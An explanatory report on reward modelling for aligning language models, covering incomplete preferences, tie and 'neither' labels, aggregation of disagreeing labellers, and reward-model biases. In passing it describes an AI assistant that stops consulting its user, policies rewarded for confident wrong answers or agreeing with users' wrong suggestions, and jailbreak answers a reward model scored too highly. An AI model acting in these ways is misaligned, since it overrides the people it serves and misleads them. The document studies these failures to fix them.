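A set of utility functions, one for each weight he accepts, can represent his preferences. One draft is better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. A+ is then better than A, but neither is ranked against B, as the small-improvement argument requires. The range of weights determines how much A must improve to rank above B. If he accepted only weights between 0.45 and 0.55, A+ would rank above B at every weight.

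A vector-valued payoff keeps the two ratings separate and ranks one draft above another only if the first is at least as good on both ratings and better on one. This requires no weights, but it leaves too many pairs of drafts unranked. E has the highest candour, so no other draft ranks above it, even though the other three all score higher than E at every weight the man accepts.

A partial order records which pairs people rank and leaves the others unranked. It makes the fewest assumptions, but it can't predict how people would rank a new draft.

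People may also be unsure of the facts, such as whether the friend could still save his café. *The shape of incomplete preferences* represents such a person by a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function. It finds that getting this representation in a convenient form requires strengthening another of the standard axioms as well as dropping completeness.

Wang proposes building the set of utility functions into an AI agent as several reward models with slightly different weights. The agent would prefer one option to another only when all the models agreed. Wang argues that an agent built to maximise one score can't recognise a hard choice, and that its uncertainty about what to do isn't a reliable sign of one, because equally good options can also produce a 50–50 split. The proposal is conceptual and untested.

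Developers would also find it hard to tell why the models disagreed. Reward models fitted to scarce data disagree because the data doesn't determine the ranking, even when people have a clear one. And if two different drafts were equally good, changing the weights would usually break the tie, so the agent would report a hard choice. Developers would need evidence about which weights people accept, and forced choices don't directly provide it.

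### How forced choices make people look unreliable

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person with two utilities who has to choose between incomparable options. She combines the utilities with a weight that varies slightly from one occasion to the next.

Suppose her weight on candour averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She always prefers A+ to A, because A+ is equally frank and more comforting. She prefers A+ to B only when the weight is above 3/7, which happens about 76% of the time. Yet A+ has the same average lead, 0.5, over both A and B. A Bradley-Terry model has to predict the same percentage for both comparisons, so it can't fit her answers, and her changes of mind about B look like mistakes.

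Benavoli and colleagues ask when an AI assistant should let its user decide. The assistant can carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or ask her. If it is certain what she wants and regards her as error-prone, asking is never best, because her errors could only make the result worse. If developers forced a consistent user to choose between options she does not rank, the assistant might therefore regard her as error-prone and stop asking her what to do.

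They show that the problem goes away if she can say that options are incomparable and the assistant uses vector-valued payoffs. By the dominance test, no other action is then better than asking a rational person. But the assistant still might not ask, because acting at once may pass the same test.

The result also depends on how certain the assistant is. An assistant that is unsure what a person wants may do best to ask her, even if it thinks she makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulations with a single utility, the version that ignored its uncertainty never asked, while versions that modelled their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues also recovered two utilities from 100 simulated choices in which the person could keep both options. Neither experiment involved a language model, so the evidence does not support a claim as broad as theirs that current preference-based training is "flawed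 from the start".

### Choosing without a ranking

An agent that has no ranking may still have to act. Suppose the assistant can send A, B or a third draft, C, which scores 5.9 for both candour and comfort. One rule allows any draft that no other draft beats at every accepted weight. It allows C as well as A and B, because A scores below C when the weight is 0.4 and B scores below C when it is 0.6. A stricter rule allows only drafts that are best at some accepted weight. It excludes C, because either A or B scores at least 6 at every weight.

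Tossing a coin between A and B supports the stricter rule, even though the rule may seem unfair to compromises. The coin toss has an average score of 6 at every weight, so every utility function ranks it above C. But neither A nor B is better than C, so the man prefers the coin toss to C while knowing that he won't prefer either outcome to C.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this conflict is general. Under Negative Dominance, one gamble is better than another only if at least one possible result of the first is better than at least one possible result of the second. If preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, this principle is incompatible with independence, the axiom about mixing options, which is also violated by limits on average harm. A policy that produces A half the time and B half the time is a gamble of this kind, so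 whether it is better than a policy that always produces C depends on which principle developers give up.

Wang describes three ways for an agent to handle a hard choice. It can leave the decision to a person, pick arbitrarily, or revise its own objectives until it prefers one option. Wang thinks picking arbitrarily is fine for a choice between holidays but often unsuitable for one like the student's. Asking a person is safer when there is time, but a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. Wang doubts that current systems can revise their objectives as people do, and warns that letting them do so could make them harder to control.

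Spizzirri argues that picking arbitrarily means giving up the claim that the system follows human values. That seems too strong when both options are acceptable. If the man would be happy to send either draft, a coin toss is consistent with everything he has said about them. The objection is stronger when the system makes the same choice for millions of people, because always picking the frank draft would then be a policy that nobody had chosen.

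### The money-pump objection

A common argument for completeness is that agents without it can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but doesn't rank either against B. If it has A+ and is offered B in exchange, it may accept. If it is then offered A for B, it may accept again. It now has A, which it considers worse than A+, even though it didn't consider either trade bad at the time. A trader could then charge it to get A+ back and repeat the cycle.

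*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies Johan Gustafsson's 2022 version of the money-pump argument as the most extensive. It also reports Elliott Thornley's reply that an agent can avoid the trap by never accepting an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. In this example, the agent would refuse A because it gave up A+ earlier. A later paper by Petersen turns this reply into a formal rule and argues that the rule protects agents with incomplete preferences from every money pump.

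The reply avoids this trap, but only if the agent remembers its earlier options. If two agents hold B and are offered A, only the one that once had A+ would have to refuse. Some critics will find that odd, since A and B are the same drafts whatever happened before. An assistant that forgets earlier conversations could also be led through the trades one request at a time. A developer could store what the assistant had turned down, or have it keep its current option unless the new one is better. The second approach is simpler and needs no memory of past offers, but it makes the agent's decisions depend on which option it started with.

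The objection therefore gives developers a reason to control how an agent handles a series of choices. It doesn't show that people must rank every option, and any rankings invented to fill the gaps could still be wrong.

### Labels for ties and for "neither"

Letting labellers declare a tie is the simplest change. Developers can then count each tie as half a win for each output, but this gives the same 50–50 result as an evenly divided group. The Rao-Kupper model, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes, gives ties their own probability instead. A labeller declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold, and

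P(A preferred to B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + ν · e^(r(B)))

Here r is the score, and ν is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. If ν = 2 and the two scores are equal, each output wins a third of the comparisons and the remaining third are ties.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) built this model into DPO and tested it on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the policy worse, but adding them to the new version did not. The new version also stayed closer to the starting policy and was better at telling ties from clear preferences. The main gain was that developers could use tied pairs instead of discarding them. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties, but it had no dataset with human-labelled ties, so it is weaker evidence about human judgements.

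A tie between two chatbots is poor evidence that they are equally capable, though it may still show that two particular outputs are about equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that a question's difficulty and subjectivity predict ties better than the closeness of the chatbots' ratings does. For example, two chatbots of very different ability may both answer an easy question correctly.

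A "neither" label can also supply the missing zero point. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, added an imaginary bad competitor with a score of zero to the Rao-Kupper model. With a tie parameter λ,

P(A wins) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + λ · e^(r(B)) + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

The formula for B swaps the two scores, and a tie takes the remaining probability. If λ = 2 and the scores are equal, the model predicts:

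| Score of both | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10% | 10% | 2% | 79% |
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 32% | 32% | 30% | 6% |

A Bradley-Terry model would predict 50–50 in every row.

Frick and colleagues trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict how well each chatbot would do on a given prompt, and used the predictions to send each prompt to the most suitable chatbot. Their best system scored 1,389 on the Arena leaderboard, compared with 1,364 for the strongest chatbot it could choose. The result doesn't show how much the "both bad" votes helped, because choosing a chatbot for each prompt could have raised the score even without those votes. The model scores chatbots, so a reward model that scores individual outputs would need its own test.

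The zero point can also drift. Chen and colleagues found that, for pairs of chatbots that had not changed, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Repeat voters became harsher too, so new voters can't explain the whole rise. But among 2024 votes that favored one answer, the stronger chatbot's share showed no trend.

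The most likely explanation is that people came to expect more as chatbots improved, although they may also have become better at spotting errors. Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, difficulty and type of prompt, but the data didn't include the prompts themselves, so some of the rise could still come from harder questions.

A reward model fitted to "neither" labels from several years would therefore mix different standards. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by measuring it on other unchanged chatbots, which reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. Developers could do the same by having people rejudge a fixed set of outputs in each round of labelling. This requires extra labels, and someone still has to decide whether the reward should follow the old standard or the new one. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking for both a forced choice and a separate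 judgement of whether each answer is acceptable, which would record the ranking and the zero point.

### Asking whether options can be compared

A "cannot compare" label is harder to use. Wang doubts that ordinary labellers could reliably distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones or from options they are unsure about, and thinks that a small group of experts able to do this would not represent the public. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how such a label changes a trained policy.

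Instead of asking labellers to make this distinction, developers could take pairs on which labels split roughly evenly, write a slightly better version of each output, and collect the four comparisons in the threshold test. Labellers would only have to say which output is better or that neither is. This is too expensive for a whole dataset, since each pair needs two new outputs and many labels, but developers could use a few hundred pairs to estimate how often a single score ranks outputs that people do not.

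## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

Even when every labeller can rank every pair of outputs, they often disagree. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, put agreement between labellers on which of two outputs is better at about 65%. But a reward model gives each output a single score, so fitting it also determines how much each labeller's judgement counts.

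### A serious harm to a minority

Suppose output A makes 80% of people better off by 1 point and the other 20% worse off by 10 points, while output B changes nothing. The average effect of A is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so B is better on average. If all labellers pick the output that is better for them, A wins 80% of comparisons and the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward ln 4 (about 1.39) higher than B's. If the starting policy produces both equally often, training with β = 0.1 makes A about a million times as common as B.

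The labels would be the same whether the minority lost 1 point or 1,000, because a comparison records which output someone prefers, not by how much. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time, but poorer students miss information they need to afford college.

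No method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. For example, suppose A is worth 0 to everyone in two populations, and half the people in each prefer B. In the first population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Comparisons split 50–50 in both populations however many labels developers collect, so this is a specification failure.

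Bradley-Terry scores do rank outputs by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every output. The first example breaks this condition because A's effects vary widely between people and B's don't vary at all.

Labellers' mistakes can reveal something about how strong their preferences are. If each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, those who gain 1 point from A pick it only 73% of the time, while those who lose 10 almost never do. These mistakes reduce the share choosing A from 80% to 58%, and its log-odds lead from 1.39 to 0.34. But A still wins, and raising the harm from 10 points to 1,000 would change almost nothing, because the minority already picks B nearly every time.

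*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much welfare can be lost in this way, and the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main results. In the model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula with every utility difference multiplied by η, so a larger η means fewer mistakes. A policy's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the policy's own average utility, calculated for the population that fits the labels and makes this ratio largest.

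For large η and no KL penalty, the worst-case distortion of Bradley-Terry training is at least about η and at most a multiple of η². No method that gets one comparison from each labeller can guarantee a distortion below about η/2, and Nash learning achieves this bound. In the worst case with η = 20, Nash learning would deliver at least about a tenth of the achievable average, while Bradley-Terry training could deliver a twentieth or less. Even the best guarantee is therefore weak, and Nash learning would also choose A in the first example, because most people prefer it.

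### How the fit counts votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is, which criterion they applied or the day of the week. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to labels with hidden context ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by its average share of wins against the others.

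The theorem assumes that developers compare all pairs equally often, that they have unlimited labels, and that each output's score can take any value whatever the others are. The proof is short. At the best fit, changing the score of output a can't lower the loss, which requires its predicted wins to match its actual wins:

sum over c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c of P(a preferred to c)

Here c ranges over all outputs, and a comparison of a with itself counts as half a win on both sides. The left side is then the same increasing function of r(a) for every output, so an output with more wins must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

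The combined judgement can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three outputs A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Output | Share of wins against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

If developers compare only A and B, A scores 0.41 higher than B. With C in the data, B scores about 0.31 higher than A, although 60% of people still prefer A to B. If a model starts out equally likely to produce A and B, training it with β = 0.1 would make A 58 times as common as B in the first case, and B about 21 times as common as A in the second.

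Nobody prefers C to B, and C could be just a wordier version of B. Language models produce many such near-copies, so the winner can depend on which paraphrases developers happened to sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to outputs that closely resemble others. If A had half the weight and B and C a quarter each, B's lead would shrink to about 0.11. The fix guarantees stable scores only if preferences change gradually between similar outputs, but here everyone prefers B to C.

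B may be the right choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable outputs over divisive ones, and that critics think this rewards blandness. But Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a similar case in which A is also better on average. In their case, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. The average values are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C, yet B gets the highest score.

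Labellers can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and their favourite, A, would come first.

Some labelling practices bring back majority rule, which puts A first. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers often take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. Every recorded share is then 0% or 100%, and the fit ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF also follows the majority when a single labeller judges each comparison. With one label per pair, though, the recorded majority is just that labeller's choice, which in this example would be B over A 40% of the time. Neither practice helps the 20%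 whom output A harms in the first example, and a majority vote among enough labellers would erase their labels altogether.

### Scores limited by their features

Real reward models don't meet the Borda theorem's condition that each output's score can be set independently, because they compute all scores from the same features. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues that when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting them can rank one output above another that every labeller prefers. Suppose the only feature is length and labellers usually prefer shorter answers. The model will then favour a short answer with the wrong dose of a medicine over a longer one with the right dose, even if every labeller prefers the longer one.

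Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error in predicting pooled preferences into a part caused by features that fail to distinguish outputs and a part caused by disagreements that no single score can fit. For example, two-thirds of people might prefer output A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. If the model's features can't distinguish A from C, it has to predict 50% for that pair, and part of its error comes from lost information. If the features distinguish all three outputs, no information is lost, but the model still can't fit the cycle.

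The paper describes this as a tradeoff in which richer features can make a reward model worse. On public datasets about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features. But a flexible model can ignore extra features, so with unlimited data, adding them never makes its best possible fit worse. In the cycle example, the best fit gives all three outputs the same score and has the same total error with either set of features. The rise in error on the public datasets probably comes from limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the model. Richer features are still worth having, though developers shouldn't expect them to remove disagreement.

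### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to give each output a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, a reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each output, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents variation across people or criteria rather than a shortage of data, so it remains even with unlimited labels. To measure disagreement in a whole dataset, they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between outputs. A lower r² means that hidden context matters more.

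The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. Some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the combined data doesn't record which criterion each label reflects. The prompts usually made the criterion clear, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite one. They then fitted reward models based on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules. Each pair contained one safe answer and one harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful answer scored higher.

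| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

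The cautious versions rank each answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution. For example, instructions for cutting down a stop sign had a higher mean than a refusal but also a wider spread, so their 1st percentile was lower. The best version preferred the harmful answer in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the single score. Without this caution, the distributional models did worse than the single score. The method also detected the mixture of criteria. The mean-and-spread version had an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together.

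This was a small test on a model that is now old. The relabelling made the hidden context stronger than in the original data, and the researchers didn't train a policy against the new scores.

A wide spread also doesn't show whose stake is larger. In the first example, A has a predicted win rate of 80% if the means differ by 0.84 and the combined standard deviation is 1, but also if the means differ by 8.4 and the standard deviation is 10. Comparisons with other outputs can help distinguish these cases, but they can't remove the basic ambiguity about average utility. Ranking by a low percentile penalises any divisive output, which might include a correct answer that a misinformed minority dislikes.

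### Telling groups of labellers apart

Developers who want to treat groups of labellers differently first have to identify those groups. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per labeller isn't enough, because it can't distinguish a group of indifferent people from an evenly divided one. Two comparisons per labeller can be enough to identify the mix of preference types if people's preferences depend on the outputs' features in a sufficiently simple way.

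Suppose each labeller judges two pairs of answers, and each pair has one frank answer and one comforting one. If everyone chooses at random, a quarter of the labellers pick the frank answer both times. If half firmly prefer frankness and half firmly prefer comfort, half pick the frank answer both times. In both populations, the frank answer gets 50% of the choices for each pair, so developers can tell the populations apart only if they record which labels came from the same person.

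Collecting more than a choice between two outputs can also help. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues that recommends three-way feedback, because two-way labels can mix the preferences of different groups so that they can't be separated again. Halpern and colleagues add that choosing the best of three outputs can identify more than choosing between two, and that the time people take to answer may indicate how strongly they feel. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in a dataset comes from lasting differences between people or from forced choices that hide answers such as "equal". Separate models for each group would make sense only if the differences are lasting.

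### What each way of combining gives up

The table applies five approaches to the first example, assuming that developers know who belongs to the minority where the approach requires it.

| Approach | Output that people get | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all labels and pick the top score | A | −1.2 |
| Count each minority label five times | B | 0 |
| Fit a model to each group and pick one at random, by group size | A 80% of the time | −0.96 |
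| Make the worst individual outcome as good as possible | B | 0 |
| Give each person their own choice | A for 80% of people, B for 20% | 0.8 |

**Pooling** takes the fewest resources and doesn't require developers to record who gave each label. Its outcome depends on who is in the labelling pool. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that chooses between two options with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry fit predicts. The paper assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features and that the questions in training match those in use. Under these assumptions, pooling has the same average effect on each person's welfare as picking a random labeller for each question and copying their choice.

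If labellers also make no mistakes, nobody can gain by lying in this setting, because the system copies labellers chosen at random and a false label only makes it less likely to do what the liar wants. Lying could help in the Borda example because the developers were looking for the single output with the highest score, so lying about C could change whether A or B won.

Weighting protects the minority only if each of its members counts more than four times as much as anyone else. Unless developers set weights for each topic, the same weight would apply to questions the minority barely cares about. Developers would also have to justify the weights to the people who count for less.

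**Separate models for groups** show where the groups disagree. Halpern and colleagues say that developers usually group labellers by demographics or by patterns in their answers. Another method, which doesn't require defining groups in advance, fits a small set of reward models so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of labellers who preferred it. A system can then show several answers, or pick a model at random so that minority views still appear. However, the system no longer behaves consistently, and people within a group may still disagree.

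Separate models don't recover the strength of preferences either. Everyone in the minority prefers B, so their labels look the same whether they value B 2 points more than A or 10. Even if their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a 10-point gap produces only one contrary label in about 22,000. Asking people how much each output matters to them would be more practical. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an ordinary least-squares fit to such ratings recovers average utility. This works only if people use the rating scale in the same way and don't exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

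**Protecting the worst-off** can mean limiting how much anyone is harmed. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise average welfare while keeping every person above a chosen floor. They prove that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it, so the calculation finds the weights that developers would otherwise have to guess. They tested this on preferences fitted to the choices of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Pooling and maximising average welfare each harmed some of these people. The floors kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but stricter floors reduced average welfare more, mainly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. These guarantees hold only for the fitted preferences, which used 15 features and may leave out things people care about.

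The result also depends on the baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare against choosing between the two options at random. On this measure, if B is always chosen in the first example, the minority gains 5 points and everyone else loses half a point. A floor of zero for everyone would therefore allow only a coin toss between A and B, even though that exposes the minority to a serious harm half the time. If the baseline is B, the same floor requires B. Floors are less restrictive across many questions, because people who lose on one can gain on another. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) addresses the related problem of limiting how much welfare each group can lose.

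**Personalisation** gives the best result in the table because nobody has to accept someone else's choice. It requires information about each user, which may be sensitive, such as the income of a student who might need a Pell Grant. Halpern and colleagues also warn that it can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

Pitis and colleagues propose including the relevant context, such as a user profile, in the reward model's input. Developers can then choose how to combine the scores for different contexts, instead of getting the Borda count by default. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to create over 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses which answer is better. Existing models sometimes failed to fully account for the context, but a seven-billion-parameter model trained on these examples did better than GPT-4 on the datasets they tested. They also found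 that 16 to 32 of a user's choices were enough to infer a useful profile.

More recent reward models still have trouble with preferences that users state outright. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a benchmark of 1,097 cases, each with four answers in different styles and a prompt tailored to each answer. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models ranked 69.97% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest accuracy at picking the right answer out of four was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing.

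Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and most of the differences are in style, so the benchmark doesn't measure conflicts between real groups. Because each prompt also states what the user wants, a single score could rank the answers correctly. The errors are therefore probably estimation failures that better training data could reduce.

Even with better data, personalisation would not work for choices that affect several people at once. In the navigation example, residents of the quiet street get the traffic whatever their settings are, so developers still have to decide how to weigh the residents' interests against the drivers'.

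## Fitting the model and testing it before use

After choosing the inputs, the question and the form of the score, developers fit the model. They usually start from a language model that already follows instructions and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number, the score. The rest of the network turns a prompt and an output into a long list of numbers called activations, and the new layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them.

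Any feature that helps predict the labels can become part of the score. If labellers chose the longer answer 60% of the time because longer answers were usually more thorough, a model can lower its loss by rewarding length, which also raises the scores of long answers that are wrong.

### What fitted models get wrong

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models for five biases of this kind. Four of the models are recent, and most of those rank near the top of public leaderboards. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Most of the tests use questions with known answers, so scoring a wrong answer above a correct one is clearly an error.

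To test whether length affected the scores, the researchers had a language model solve school maths problems many times and kept one correct answer of about 170 words and one incorrect answer of about 180 words for each problem. The language model then rewrote the correct answer at about 480 words. The table gives the share of problems on which the correct answer outscored the incorrect one. The last column shows the result after a correction explained in the next subsection.

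| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, on Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, on Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute, on Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, on Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model does no better than guessing when the two answers are about equally long, and it favours the correct answer only when it is the longer one. The newer models err in the opposite direction and lose 7.5 to 25 points when the correct answer is long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

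The penalty shows only when the length changes and the content stays fixed, so a simple correlation between length and score would not have revealed it. On a broad public benchmark, the scores of all four newer models rise with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, perhaps because the longer answers there are often better.

Hedging has a larger effect. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at scoring them above incorrect ones by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by between 9.4 and 30.6 points for individual models. Given two copies of the same wrong answer to a maths problem, one hedged and one not, the Skywork model built on Llama scored the hedged copy higher only 0.7% of the time. Training a policy against that score would reward it for sounding certain when it is wrong.

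The test for agreement adds a suggestion to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is 12". Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right without a suggestion. When the suggested answer was wrong, the models scored it above the correct answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also depended on whether the correct answer was listed as A, B, C or D. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 points for the Llama-based Skywork model on a general knowledge test to 27.7 points for the DeBERTa model on maths.

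The evidence on writing style is weaker. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how typical a text was of that model compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Some of this correlation may reflect quality, because text typical of a stronger model may also be better.

### Removing a bias from a fitted model

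Fein and colleagues also tried to remove these biases without refitting the models. They collected a reward model's activations for examples with and without a feature, such as hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction, p. They then removed the part of each output's activations, h, that lies along it:

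h_new = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component. If w is the list of weights that turns activations into a score, the score changes from w · h to w · h − α(p · h)(p · w).

Suppose h = (3, 4), the length direction is p = (1, 0) and w = (0.5, 1). Removing the length direction lowers the score from 5.5 to 4, because length contributed 1.5 points. If the first weight were −0.5, the score would rise from 2.5 to 4. The operation therefore removes either a reward or a penalty for length, which is why it helped both the DeBERTa model and the newer ones.

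The correction worked well for length and hedging, and for position in some models. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell from 22.6 points to about zero. Removing the length, hedging and position directions together lowered average benchmark accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The practical gain was modest, however, with average accuracy rising from 62.1% to 62.8% when the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to new maths problems. The correction also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, so the DeBERTa model went back to guessing.

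The right strength varies between reward models. In a related test, each answer ended with a confidence label of low, medium or high, and the researchers measured the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether the answering model could answer correctly. With α = 1, this correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork model on Qwen 8B but fell from 0.27 to 0.10 for the Allen Institute model, which did better at α = 0.5.

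This method did not work for agreement with the user. On one set of tasks, removing the agreement direction cut how often the Qwen 8B model followed a wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut how often a correct suggestion fixed the model's mistakes, from 57.0% to 16.8%. A single direction barely distinguishes agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. Fein and colleagues think style is also too entangled with content to be removed this way. Even successfully removing one bias may lead a policy to exploit another once training starts.

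These are biases that someone thought to look for. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) observes that most work on reward-model bias either targets one named bias at a time or requires specifying the misleading feature in advance, while methods that discover new biases don't remove them. Developers therefore need several kinds of test, and it makes sense to start with the easiest to run.

### Three questions about each harm

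Before testing a model, developers can list the harms they care about and ask three questions about each:

- Is the harm in the model's input?
- Could labellers see it?
- Can the form of the score put the outputs in the right order?

If any answer is no, more labels of the same kind will not help.

| Harm | In the input? | Visible to labellers? | Can the form rank it? | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
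| A colleague's cancelled booking, when only the final report is shown | No | No | Yes | Show the log to both |
| Extra traffic on a quiet street, scored one conversation at a time | No | No | Yes | Add traffic counts and ask about residents |
| Any added risk of harm, if safety must always come first | Yes | Yes | No | The form of the score, or the goal |
| A wrong dose in a medical answer | Yes | Yes, given expertise and time | Yes | Collect more or better labels |

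Each question has a simple check. To check the input, developers can write out exactly what the model would receive in a harmful case and a harmless one, and see whether the two texts differ. To check the labellers, they can tell a few careful people which harm to look for and test whether they can spot it. If they do no better than chance, ordinary labels will contain almost no information about that harm. To check the model's form, developers can write down the ranking they want and see whether any scores produce it.

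This takes little time and doesn't require a fitted model, but it only covers harms on the list. Three yeses don't mean the model learned anything about the harm, because labellers may miss a fault they are able to see, as Wen and colleagues' hurried evaluators did.

### Pairs that differ only in the harm

To find out what the model learned, developers can take a set of good outputs, add a particular harm to a copy of each, and count how often the model scores the original higher. To test for wrong doses, for example, they would copy several hundred medical answers and change only the number of milligrams.

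The number of pairs depends on the claim that the test has to support. These figures use the usual 95% confidence level:

| Claim | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| The model does better than guessing, if it really gets 60% right | 194 |
| The model gets about 90% right, give or take 3 points | 385 |
| The model fails on fewer than 1% of pairs, if the test finds no failures | 299 |
| The model fails on fewer than 0.1% of pairs, if the test finds no failures | 2,995 |

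With the first figure, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The third is based on the chance that a model that fails on 1% of pairs would still pass every pair tested. For n pairs, that chance is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299.

The counts assume that the pairs are independent. If developers make 300 pairs by filling in 30 templates ten times each, and the model treats every version of a template alike, they have only 30 independent observations. Thirty passes would rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%.

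A repaired model can appear better than the old one by chance. Suppose it gets 12 pairs right that the old model got wrong, and gets 4 wrong that the old model got right. If the repair had no effect, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur about 8% of the time.

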